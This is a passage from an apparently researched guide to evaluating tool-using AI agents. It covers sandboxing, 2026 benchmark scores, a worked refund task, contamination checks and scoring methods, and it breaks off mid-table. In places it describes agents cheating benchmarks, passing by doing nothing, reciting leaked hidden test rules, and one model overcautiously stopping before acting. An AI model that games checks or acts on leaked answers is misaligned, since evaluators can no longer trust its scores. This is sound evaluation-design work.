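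This complicates tests of error recovery, because they reward persistence and, by the definition above, must include an obstacle that the agent can get round. In a trajectory, trying another search after one fails looks much like trying another password after a refusal. The task should therefore make clear which obstacles are faults to work around and which are rules to obey. The environment should enforce the rules, and breaking one should count as a failure even if the final answer is right.

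Toolathlon's containers keep tasks from interfering with each other, but an agent with a working Google account can still change things on Google's servers. A safer setup blocks all network traffic except to addresses the task needs. The block has to be in the network settings, where the agent can't change it, rather than in the prompt. The accounts should be disposable and hold no real money or data. A local email server also helps, because its messages can't reach the public. Someone should watch the log of outgoing requests during the test, since an agent can do a lot before anyone reads the results.

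Read-only web access is safer than full access, but it can still cause harm. Opening a link can confirm a subscription or cancel a booking, and a badly written agent can overload a small website with requests.

### Current results by domain

The table gives leading scores from 2026, plus one from December 2025. R&D World (2026) collected most of the June figures from the developers' own reports. The Toolathlon and MCP-Atlas scores come from Agentpedia, a website that lists results from Anthropic's system card, its published report on a model's tests. OpenAI announced the 98.7% when it released GPT-5.2. The November coding and AutomationBench figures come from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

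| Domain | Test | Leading score | Date | Still separates the best models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | τ²-bench, phone company | 98.7%, GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | No |
| Customer service | CoreCraft | 77.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | Yes |
| Office work | MCP-Atlas | 83.3%, Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Probably not for long |
| Office work | OSWorld-Verified | 85.4%, Claude Mythos Preview | June 2026 | Barely |
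| Office work | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes |
| Office work | Toolathlon | 61.7%, Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes |
| Office work | AutomationBench | 53.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | Yes |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | 95.5%, Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | No |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0%, Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Barely |
| Coding | FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Yes |
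| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Yes |
| Web research | BrowseComp | 88.0%, Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Barely |

The table is useful for comparing models on the same test. It doesn't show that agents are better at one domain than another, because much of the score depends on how hard the test is. Coding scores alone range from 49% to 95%. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix known faults in software, while FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the fix is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept.

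In customer service, the phone-company part of τ²-bench is saturated. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 led it in June with a score of nearly 99%, which leaves little room for improvement. CoreCraft is now more informative.

Office work has more unsolved tests. The best score on Toolathlon rose from 38.6% in 2025 to 61.7% by June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.9%, about two tasks behind. OSWorld-Verified is closer to being solved. Three of Anthropic's models scored between 85.0% and 85.4%, and Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. OSWorld 2.0 leaves more room for improvement, but Vellum, a software company, points out that it has two scoring methods. Scores from different developers are comparable only if they used the same method.

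On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Fable 5.2 53.9% to 51.4%. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The published Fable result leaves out nine tasks in which a fallback model was used.

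An evaluation whose command-line tasks touch on security may measure a model's safeguards against misuse instead of its use of tools. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to a different model when its safeguards apply, which happened in 20.9% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1. It scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as equally capable, scored 88.0%. The safeguards probably explain much of the difference.

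Claude Fable 5.2 leads both of the newer coding tests in the table. On FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. But Franzen notes that Fable ran at a very high effort setting, which lets a model reason for longer, and Carbon at a medium one. Vonk (2026) also stresses in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that Anthropic took all the measurements in its comparison itself. Several cells for rival models are empty. A lead of a few points in such a comparison doesn't prove much. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November, performed about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task.

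GPT-6.2 Astra is the strongest model on scientific work with tools. It leads Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which covers research workflows, 9 percentage points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. It also set a new high on the Vals Science Index, where models interpret real biological data and run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. On CritPt v2, a test of physics reasoning, it comes second to Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). So even within science, the ranking depends on whether the test involves doing research or reasoning about it.

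The same release brought no improvement on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol lost 3 points, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. A new model can improve in one domain and get worse in another, so it makes sense to test in the domain where people will use it.

BrowseComp, the web test, is close to saturated. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored about 84% as single agents. Some of the remaining questions may have outdated or disputed answers, so the highest achievable score could be below 100%.

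### Match the environment to the purpose

An evaluator should start from the decision the test will inform. A company that wants an agent to answer customers needs a test with a simulated customer and the company's own policy, and a high coding score is little evidence that an agent can do that job. A saturated test is nearly useless for comparing the best models, but it is still useful as a quick check that a new harness works or that a cheaper model is good enough.

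The model is often the largest running cost. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at its high setting and $44.70 at its maximum. It scored lower at the maximum than at the setting just below. Running 100 tasks five times would cost $3,360 at the high setting and $22,350 at the maximum. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task on a broader set of tests. On a limited budget, a few well-chosen tasks in a realistic environment are usually more useful than a thousand easy ones. Evaluators can develop the tasks with a cheap model, then run the expensive models once the environment resets properly.

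If the budget allows two environments, they should have different weaknesses. A local copy of a company's software gives repeatable scores, and a short, closely watched trial on the live service can show whether the copy left out something important.

| Purpose | Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the harness, or study one kind of error | Mock functions | Low | Exact | Very low | None |
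| Test conversation and adherence to a policy | Simulated business with a simulated user, as in τ²-bench | Medium | Exact data, varying conversation | High to build, low to run | Very low |
| Test finding and combining information from many services | MCP servers that store nothing, as in MCP-AgentBench | Medium | High, unless the information changes | Low | Low |
| Test office work that changes records in several applications | Local copies of real applications, as in Toolathlon | High | High | High to build, moderate to run | Low without outside accounts |
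| Test software that has only a screen interface | Virtual desktop, as in OSWorld | High | High | High, because runs are slow | Low without network access |
| Test coding, system administration or scientific computing | Command line in a container, as in Terminal-Bench | High | High | Moderate | Low without network access |
| Test research on current information | Live web with read-only access, as in BrowseComp | Very high | Low | Moderate | Moderate, even with monitoring |
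| Test purchases, posts or bookings | Copies of websites, as in WebArena | Fairly high | High | High to build | Low without network access |

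## Write tasks that require the skill

Besides a good environment, the evaluator needs tasks that an agent without the skill will fail. These are difficult to write because an agent can also pass by remembering the answer, guessing it or finding a route that the evaluator overlooked. A hypothetical task, refunding one item in a three-item order, shows where these problems arise and how to fix them.

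### The refund task

The task takes place in a simulated shop for kitchen goods, where a second language model plays the customer. It is 5 December. The customer gives her email address and writes that a kettle from her last order leaks and she wants her money back. Her order contains two kettles and a toaster, and `get_order` returns this record:

```json
{
  "order_id": "ord_k7f2q",
  "payment_id": "pay_x93dm",
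  "shipment_id": "shp_b4w8t",
  "status": "delivered",
  "items": [
    {"line_id": "ln_p2c", "name": "Kettle, red", "list_price": 40.00},
    {"line_id": "ln_v8r", "name": "Kettle, white", "list_price": 40.00},
    {"line_id": "ln_h5j", "name": "Toaster", "list_price": 60.00}
  ]
}
```

The shop was selling the second kettle at half price, so the customer paid only $20 for the white one. The agent can find that amount only from `get_payment` and the delivery date, 28 October, only from `get_shipment`. The customer also has an older order from June that includes a white kettle, and `list_orders` returns that order first.

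The agent has twelve tools. Six look things up: `find_customer`, `list_orders`, `get_order`, `get_payment`, `get_shipment` and `search_products`. The other six make changes: `refund_item`, `refund_order`, `issue_store_credit`, `create_exchange`, `update_address` and `log_refusal`. To use `refund_item`, the agent has to supply the payment's identifier, the item's identifier and an amount.

The simulated customer knows that the white kettle is the one that leaks, but says so only if the agent asks. She doesn't remember what she paid, so she can't correct a wrong amount. She turns down replacements and store credit.

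The agent's instructions contain the shop's policy:

- The shop refunds faulty items up to 45 days after delivery.
- The refund is the amount charged for that item, and it goes to the original card. Returning one item doesn't change the price of the others.
- The agent must tell the customer the amount and wait for her agreement before refunding anything.
- If the policy rules out a refund, the agent must log the refusal with the reason.

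The agent must refund $20 to the original card for item `ln_v8r` and make no other changes, including a second refund, store credit or any change to the June order. After the run, a program can check the database against these requirements.

| Element of the task | Demand it tests |
|---|---|
| `refund_order` and `issue_store_credit` beside the right tool | Choosing among tools |
| Random identifiers that lead from customer to order to payment | Chaining dependent calls |
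| The half-price charge, which only the payment record contains | Finding hidden state |
| Two kettles in one order | Asking for missing information |
| List prices in the order record, and the wrong order first in the list | Recovering from an incomplete or misleading result |
| A 45-day limit, where many shops allow 30 | Using the information given instead of memory |
| The forbidden changes | Doing what the task requires and nothing more |

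The shortest successful route takes five calls: `find_customer`, `list_orders`, `get_order`, `get_payment` and `refund_item`. It doesn't include `get_shipment`, so an agent that never checks the delivery date can still pass by luck. The evaluator therefore needs a second version in which the parcel arrived on 14 October, 52 days earlier, and the agent must refuse. In a third version, the customer means the red kettle and the right amount is $40, so an agent that always assumes the white one fails. Counting the set as passed only if the agent passes every version removes most of the luck.

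If the shop's policy didn't require a logged refusal, an agent could pass the version that ends in a refusal by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In one of these tasks, the agent should look up a ticket, see that it is non-refundable and turn the customer down, which leaves the database unchanged.

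Other shortcuts come from the tools. If `refund_item` rejected $40 with a message that the customer had paid only $20, or if its description included "for example, 20.00", the agent would get the answer without looking for it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives a judge model a checklist for finding such leaks in prompts, tool definitions and earlier results, and counts a leak as a flaw even if the agent ignored it. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, suggests testing more directly by telling an agent to cheat and seeing whether it succeeds. An audit of five public command-line benchmarks found that agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks by cheating.

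### Set the tool against the model's memory

*ToolFailBench* applies the idea behind the 45-day limit on a large scale, using tools that contradict what a model probably remembers. For instance, a tool might give a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggests about $180. The 1,000 tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, with nine tools for each profession. A quarter of the tasks are controls that need no tool, such as explaining an investment method.

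The best of 19 models, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its result faithfully in 86.33% of the tasks that needed one. It skipped the tool in 11.8% and ignored the result in 1.7%. Most other models also failed more often by skipping the tool than by ignoring its result. Llama 3.1 70B called a tool in 78% of the control tasks, which didn't need one, while Qwen2.5 72B, a model of about the same size, never did. Without the control tasks, the evaluator would have missed these unnecessary calls.

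These results depend heavily on the instructions, though. The finance prompt describes the tool's result as "ground truth", forbids the model to replace it with a remembered value, and lists the kinds of question to answer without a tool, so the scores partly measure how well the model follows instructions. An evaluator who wants to know what a model does by default should also run the tasks without these instructions. Each task is a single question with one expected call, so the method works best as a component of a longer task.

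A simple way to check whether an agent can answer an existing task from memory is to remove a tool the task needs. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) did this with tasks from public datasets, and some agents still produced the correct output. In 91 of 100 such cases the researchers checked by hand, the agent had called none of the required tools. They suggest memorised answers as one explanation. In the refund task, an agent that proposes $20 without `get_payment` has either guessed or found a leak.

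### Test whether to call at all

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) test how well models decide whether to call a tool. They started with the human-written questions in BFCL that need a tool. A language model then made two altered copies of each suitable question. One leaves out a required input, so the tested model should ask for it. The other asks for something related that the tool can't provide, so the tested model should say so. For example, a model with access only to student records might get a question about grades. The test has 3,652 questions. Besides calling, asking and declining, the model can choose to answer directly, which is always wrong.

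GPT-4o got 61.3% on a 300-question sample and GPT-4 Turbo got 64.3%. Those models are long out of date, but the training experiments are still useful. When Ross and colleagues added their examples to a small model's training, its When2Call accuracy rose from 48% to 68%, but its accuracy on ordinary BFCL calls fell from 58% to 52% because it had become too cautious. This is another reason to pair tasks that require restraint with tasks that require action. Ross and colleagues also estimate that only 92% of their generated questions are sound, so small differences between high scores would mean little.

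This suggests two more versions of the refund task. In one, the order contains a single kettle, so the agent doesn't need to ask which kettle leaks. In the other, `refund_item` is missing, and the agent should say that it can't help instead of refunding the whole order.

When2Call has no questions that a model can properly answer by itself. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) has 398 such tasks, including translation and summarising, among its 1,076. GPT-5.5 passed 87% of the 398, but it completed only 33% without calling a tool. This looks much worse than the control results in ToolFailBench, perhaps because the models there had instructions on when not to call. How much a needless call matters depends on the tool. An evaluation can reasonably report a needless lookup separately instead of failing the run, but a needless refund should fail it.

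### Make an easy task harder

When leading models pass nearly every task, the evaluator needs harder ones. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, automate this for τ²-bench. Authors usually write a story first and then work out which calls it requires, which tends to produce the same few combinations of tools. TASTE starts with the calls:

1. A simple statistical model learns which tools plausibly follow one another, using a language model's verdicts on thousands of sample sequences.
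2. It generates 2,000 sequences. A program groups similar ones and picks a representative from each group.
3. A language model writes a customer, a request and database records to fit each sequence.
4. Another model makes the task harder without changing the correct calls. The customer may become vague or make false claims, and the database may gain decoys, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

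The resulting benchmark, τᶜ-bench, has 278 tasks in the same three domains and cost $725 to generate. Keren and colleagues compared it with a corrected edition of the original tasks. On the corrected edition, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% in five of its six combinations of domain and simulated customer. On τᶜ-bench, its scores in those five fell to between 44% and 61%. The table compares Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same model playing the customer in every run.

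| Domain | Gemini 3 Flash, original | Gemini 3 Flash, harder | Claude Sonnet 4.6, original | Claude Sonnet 4.6, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 72% | 34% | 72% | 64% |
| Retail | 88% | 44% | 67% | 54% |
| Phone company | 90% | 55% | 81% | 72% |

Gemini matched or beat the other model on the original tasks but did worse on all the harder ones. The new tasks therefore change how the two models compare as well as lowering their scores, so choosing between them based on the old benchmark could have been a mistake.

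The cause of the drop is less clear. The correct sequence for an airline task grew from an average of 2.8 calls to 11.4, so the tasks became longer as well as more confusing. With the sequence held fixed, the added confusion alone lowered success by 36% to 55% when Gemini 3 Pro rewrote the tasks, and by 16% to 37% when GPT-5.2 did. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on which model writes the tasks, and a fall from 90% to 55% doesn't measure how inflated the original benchmark's scores were.

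### Label what makes each task hard

Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, record the sources of difficulty in each task. Their 134 tasks are for personal assistants that work across a user's email, calendar, files and other services. The researchers use six labels:

- The task needs several services.
- The starting data contain errors.
- The user leaves part of the goal unstated.
- The agent has to keep stored knowledge up to date.
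- Something changes during the run.
- The agent has to check its result again after such a change.

Long and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in a model's scores across tasks the labels and the domain each explained. Among the strongest models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code, the labels explained 18.6% and the domain 9.6%. For the middle group, the figures were 21.1% and 12.9%. For the weakest models, the labels explained slightly less than the domain, 16.1% against 17.7%. An evaluator comparing strong agents will therefore learn more by varying the kind of difficulty than by adding another domain.

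Even so, labels and domain together leave over 70% of the variation among strong models unexplained, so much of what makes a particular task hard is missing from this scheme. The effects of single labels are also uncertain. Tasks with an unstated goal scored 17.4 points lower on average, and tasks that required a second check scored 20.6 points lower, but few tasks had that label.

Under this scheme, the refund task has an unstated goal but needs only one service. If `get_payment` were unavailable and the agent had to find the receipt in the customer's email, the task would need two services. Adding one difficulty at a time shows which one made the agent fail.

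Some low scores reflect caution. Long and colleagues observe that Claude Opus 4.8, which ranked ninth of 17 models, sometimes worked out the right action but stopped before sending an email or submitting a form. In the refund task, the customer's agreement makes it clear that the agent may act.

### Prove that the task is solvable

A task that no agent can pass looks just like a very hard one. The usual safeguard is a reference solution, a script that performs the task and passes the check. Bercovich warns that such scripts often contain knowledge an agent couldn't have. A script that refunds $20 for `ln_v8r` without looking anything up proves that the check accepts the right answer, but not that an agent could find it. The script should start from the customer's email address and look up everything else.

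TASTE also has an agent attempt each task with the correct calls as hints. The calls are shuffled and some inputs are blanked out, so the agent has to find the missing inputs by talking to the customer and using the tools. Keren and colleagues tried this check on 136 older tasks, 17 of which had known faults. It rejected a quarter of the valid airline tasks and about a sixth of the valid retail ones. All the airline tasks it accepted were valid, as were 97% of the retail ones, which implies that it accepted about two of the nine faulty retail tasks. In a batch with more faulty tasks, the share of faulty ones among those accepted would be higher.

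Human review is also necessary, but it too misses flaws. For LiveClawBench, three people independently reviewed each task, ran it and read an agent's trajectory. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers screened the tasks. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 tasks and found flawed tests in 59.4% of those it audited. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working solutions because the tests required a detail the task never mentioned. The refund task would have the same fault if its check required the reason code "leak" and no instruction listed the codes. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

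The tasks that every model fails are worth examining first. Keren and colleagues examined all 15 such tasks in τᶜ-bench by hand and concluded that they were valid.

### Keep the answers out of training

Once a task is public, its answer can enter a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) presents evidence that this has become more common. One Terminal-Bench 4.0 task requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify the singers' ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving 63 tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in nine of them, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

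Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, can memorize whole test sets. After answering one question from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems with their solutions, including a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of the set in this way. It had the highest average of four models over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%, but fell to last place, at 68.6%, when the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

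The most practical test for agents is to change the task slightly. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The drops may be partly because the altered tasks are harder. Testing both versions on a model that has never seen the originals would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

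Changing only the names and identifiers in the refund task won't prevent memorization, because a model could have already learned to account for the half-price kettle. The evaluator should also change the rules between versions. One version might apply the discount to the toaster instead, and another might require the customer to repay a discount if she returns one item of a pair. The evaluator should keep some versions private. A model that does much better on the public versions has probably seen them.

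### Do hard tasks still resemble work?

Tasks designed to defeat agents can end up unlike anything a real user would ask. In one of TASTE's retail tasks, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time because she has supposedly closed it. In the harder version, she claims to be a "Platinum Elite" customer, insists on paying from a PayPal account that isn't on file, and says her gift card has a balance of $1,000. Few real customers make so many mistakes and false claims in one conversation, so a model could fail this task and still serve ordinary customers well.

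Bercovich therefore recommends problems that someone has had to solve, and objects to difficulty that comes from clerical details. If an agent fails because it wrote a dollar sign in an amount field, the failure shows only that it got the format wrong. *RealClawBench* (2026) goes further and reconstructs its 281 tasks from real sessions between developers and the OpenClaw assistant.

However, a random sample of real sessions may contain few of the awkward cases in which agents differ, because much everyday work is routine. The easy benchmarks aren't representative of real work. Long and colleagues argue that benchmark authors tend to choose tasks that are simple to simulate and check, which leaves out work that spans several services or starts from messy data. Keren and colleagues say their own unhardened tasks are also unrepresentative, because real requests are often ambiguous and change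 midway.

This reply justifies making tasks hard, but not every way of making them hard. A sensible rule is to add only difficulties that occur in real records of the work, and to combine no more of them in one task than occur together in those records. Half-price offers, similar products and old orders would all meet this rule in most shops. Scores on such tasks can show which agent handles awkward cases better. To estimate how often an agent will succeed on an ordinary day, the evaluator needs a separate, unfiltered sample of real requests.

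## Score each run

When a run ends, the evaluator has to decide from the trajectory and the final state of the environment whether the agent succeeded. A person could do this in a few minutes for one run of the refund task. The run passes if the shop has refunded $20 for the white kettle to the original card, the customer agreed to that amount first, and nothing else has changed. But an evaluation of several models on a few hundred tasks produces thousands of runs, so a program or a judge model usually decides. Each of the common methods scores some plausible run of the refund task incorrectly.

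### Compare the calls with a reference

The simplest method compares the agent's calls with a list of correct ones. Inspect Evals' *BFCL* shows a typical record from the Berkeley leaderboard. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one function available, and the reference is a single line:

```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
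```

BFCL can run some calls and check what they return, but to cover thousands of functions it needed a method that doesn't run them. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares syntax trees, which break a call down into the function's name, the name of each input and each value. Because the method compares trees instead of text, an extra space makes no difference.

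The comparison is otherwise strict. *UniACE* (2026) restates the rules as instructions for a judge model: the function name, input names and number of calls must all match exactly. According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), list items must also be in the right order, and one wrong call fails a task that needs several.

Suppose the reference for the refund task is the shortest successful route, which has five calls. A careful agent that also calls `get_shipment` to check that the customer is within the 45-day limit makes six calls and fails. An agent that never checks the date passes. An agent that issues the refund before the customer has agreed also passes, because the comparison ignores the conversation.

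BFCL doesn't apply these rules to its longer tasks. After each turn of the conversation, it compares the simulated system's state with the expected state and checks that the trajectory contains the minimum necessary calls, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*. It allows extra calls, such as listing a directory twice. The careful agent would pass this version, but an agent that found a necessary fact by an unexpected route could still fail. Strict matching is best kept for single calls with one right answer.

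### Inspect the final state

A state check examines the final state of the environment, not the steps the agent took to reach it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) favours τ-bench partly because comparing the final database with a target removes subjectivity from scoring. In the refund task, the program looks for one new refund with the right item, amount and payment, then checks that every other record still matches the starting copy. The careful agent passes, and an agent that refunds $40 or adds store credit fails.

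But the agent that refunds $20 without waiting for the customer to agree passes too, because the database looks the same either way. So does an agent that makes the correct refund and then tells the customer to expect $40.

A state check can also be too strict. If the refund record has a free-text field for the reason, "kettle leaks" and "leaking kettle" are different strings, and a program that compares whole records will fail one of them. The program should compare only the fields that the task determines, and also catch new or altered records elsewhere.

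State checks also rely on the tools working as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested 34 tools that change state, across four benchmarks, and confirmed seven defects. In AgentDojo, a tool for booking rental cars repeats the end time in its success message but doesn't store it. In τ²-bench, a tool that adds mobile data is described as requiring an active phone line, but the code that enforces this was disabled, so a call on a suspended line added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 artificial runs that include this mistake, and the benchmark's checker rewarded all of them. When they repaired the tool, the checker failed the runs. None of the benchmark's own reference solutions triggers the defect, so there is no evidence that it has distorted published scores.

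MedAgentBench, a simulated system of patient records, has a more serious problem. When an agent tries to add or change a record, the harness replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no record changes. The paper discloses this simplification, but the agent isn't told. The grader then treats the harness's message as evidence of success. A pass on these tasks shows that the agent sent the expected request, so the test is closer to call matching than to a state check.

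### Require some events and forbid others

An evaluator who cares about the order of events can check for them directly. ToolSandbox, which Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, developed at Apple, defines milestones, which must happen during a run, and minefields, which must not. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. It has four milestones:

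1. The cellular setting changes to on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right inputs, before or after the setting changes.
3. After both of these, the agent calls `send_message` with the right inputs.
4. The message database then contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the right text.

The scorer rates how closely each step of the run matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then considers every way of pairing milestones with steps that respects the required order, and keeps the pairing with the highest average, $S_+$. It does the same for the minefields to get $S_-$. The final score is

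$$\text{score} = S_+ \times \mathbb{1}[S_- = 0]$$

where the last term is 1 if no forbidden event occurred and 0 otherwise. One forbidden event therefore wipes out all credit. In a task where the agent has no way to find the current time, for example, calling the tool that calculates a time difference is forbidden, because the agent would have to invent one of the inputs.

For the refund task, the milestones might be finding the order, reading the payment record, asking which kettle leaks, getting the customer's agreement and creating the correct refund. With these milestones, an evaluator can detect an agent that issues the refund before asking the customer. But an agent that does everything right until the last step, then enters the red kettle's identifier, still meets four of the five milestones and scores at least 0.8. An evaluator who wants a pass or fail result should require a perfect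 match on the final state, or make any wrong refund a minefield.

Minefields can also reward an agent for doing very little. In the original 2024 results, a small Mistral model scored 76.8 out of 100 on tasks with insufficient information, while GPT-4o scored 42.0. On tasks that needed several calls, Mistral scored 9.5 and GPT-4o scored 80.1. Mistral often failed to call tools when it should have, so it rarely made a forbidden call. The do-nothing agent in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* benefited from the same weakness in τ-bench.

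The main drawback is the work involved. Two experts created ToolSandbox's 1,032 test cases, and Lu and colleagues report that writing milestones took many iterations and deep knowledge of the tools. ToolSandbox also doesn't cover mandatory confirmation, which the refund policy requires, so an evaluator would have to add a milestone for it and decide what counts as agreement.

### Measure how far the run gets before a call fails

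Two agents can reach the same final state even though one made no errors and the other made several. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the difference. A prefix is the first part of a run, up to some call. It is executable if every call in it names an available tool, has valid inputs, uses values that exist and meets the tool's conditions. A program checks this without a reference route or a judge model.

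In one example, an agent has to delete a contact. It enters the phone number where the tool needs the contact's identifier, and the tool rejects the call. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. The run passes a state check, but its first executable prefix is empty because the first call failed.

Let $T$ be the number of calls in a run and $F$ the position of the first failed call, with $F = T + 1$ if none fails. The share of the run completed before the first failure is

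$$\frac{F-1}{T}$$

Suppose an agent in the refund task passes the order's identifier to `get_payment`, gets an error, corrects the input and finishes the job. It makes six calls and the fourth one fails, so it scores $(4-1)/6 = 0.5$. Rezaeian and colleagues average this score over all runs. They also report the share of runs without any failed call, and how often agents succeed after a failure.

These measures can differ greatly from the success rate. In one experiment, Llama 4 Maverick wrote a plan and then followed it on 200 BFCL tasks. It succeeded on 148 of them (74%), but 138 of those successful runs (93%) included a failed call. Only 10 of the 200 runs had no failed call, and all 10 succeeded.

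With GPT-5.4, a plan-following agent succeeded on 94% of the BFCL tasks whether or not a model checked the plan before the agent acted on it. But the share of runs with no failed call rose from 47% without the check to 94% with it. Success rate alone would show no difference between these two agents, although the unchecked one would be a much worse choice where failed calls cost money. The check didn't help as consistently on the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, a later version of τ²-bench.

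Executable calls aren't necessarily correct, as Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that refunds $40 still gets a perfect score, because `refund_item` accepts any amount. The measure also penalises sensible exploration. In ToolSandbox's text-message task, an agent may not discover that cellular service is off until it tries to send the message. A good agent can lose points on any task with an obstacle like this, and the definition of sophisticated tool use requires such obstacles. The measure works best as a supplement to the success rate.

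### Ask a judge model

Some requirements are hard to check with a program. If the agent asks "Shall I put the $20 back on your card?" and the customer replies "go on then", the customer has agreed, but a search for the word "yes" would miss it. A judge model can read the conversation and compare it with a rubric, but it can also be fooled. If it sees only the final reply, it will probably pass an agent that writes "I've refunded your $20" without having called `refund_item`.

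Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested how well judges assess tool calls. Five models planned calls for 3,808 synthetic workplace requests, each in an easy, a medium and a hard wording. A program compared each plan with a verified reference on four points: the choice of tools, the names of the inputs, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. Six judge models then scored the same plans, both with and without seeing the reference. If the program gives a plan $p$ on one point and the judge gives it $\ell$, their agreement is

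$$1 - |p - \ell|$$

averaged over the four points and all the plans.

Verma and colleagues report that agreement on the hard requests settled between 77% and 82% when the judges had no reference. Individual results ranged from 69% on the weakest model's plans to 85% on the strongest's. The choice of judge mattered much less than which model wrote the plans. An open model with 20 billion parameters did almost as well as GPT-5.4, and a panel of all six judges scored 79.5%, slightly below the best single judge. A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes, and these judges mostly made the same ones.

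Letting one judge reason at length before answering changed its agreement by at most 0.3 percentage points. For one combination of judge and planning model, a structured rubric with a separate score for each criterion raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. For another combination, the rubric raised agreement by less, and on hard requests it lowered agreement by 0.8 points.

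Showing the judge a correct reference sometimes lowered agreement, by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 1.5 for GPT-5.4. In one request, a user with some contaminated cheese wanted the bacteria's growth rate, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life. The plan left out the call for the shelf life. Gemini gave the order of the calls full marks when it saw the complete reference and half marks when it didn't, although it gave the half marks for a fault that the plan didn't have. Verma and colleagues then gave the judges references from unrelated requests. On medium and hard requests, Gemini's agreement was exactly the same as with the right reference, so it seems to have reacted more to the presence of a reference than to its contents.

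The program isn't a perfect standard either. When one plan swapped two calls that didn't depend on each other, the program scored the order 0.33 and the judge gave it full marks, which seems more reasonable. The program also ignores input values, so refunds of $20 and $40 would get the same score. A human annotator who checked 120 hard records agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores. But the judges did even worse against the annotator's corrected scores, agreeing with only 68.0% to 79.4% of them, so the program's strictness can't explain most of the gap.

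These judges assessed plans that nobody had executed, and newer models may be better at it. Even so, judges need testing on the kind of task they will score, and a larger judge or a panel won't necessarily fix their mistakes.

### Compare benchmark verdicts with expert verdicts

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) audited four tool-use benchmarks. Three experts reviewed the complete record of each run, including the tool results and any changes to the environment, and decided whether the agent had done what the user asked. They resolved disagreements among themselves, and the review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. The benchmarks' verdicts differed from the experts' on 92 of 496 tasks.

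| Benchmark | How it scores | Model tested | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
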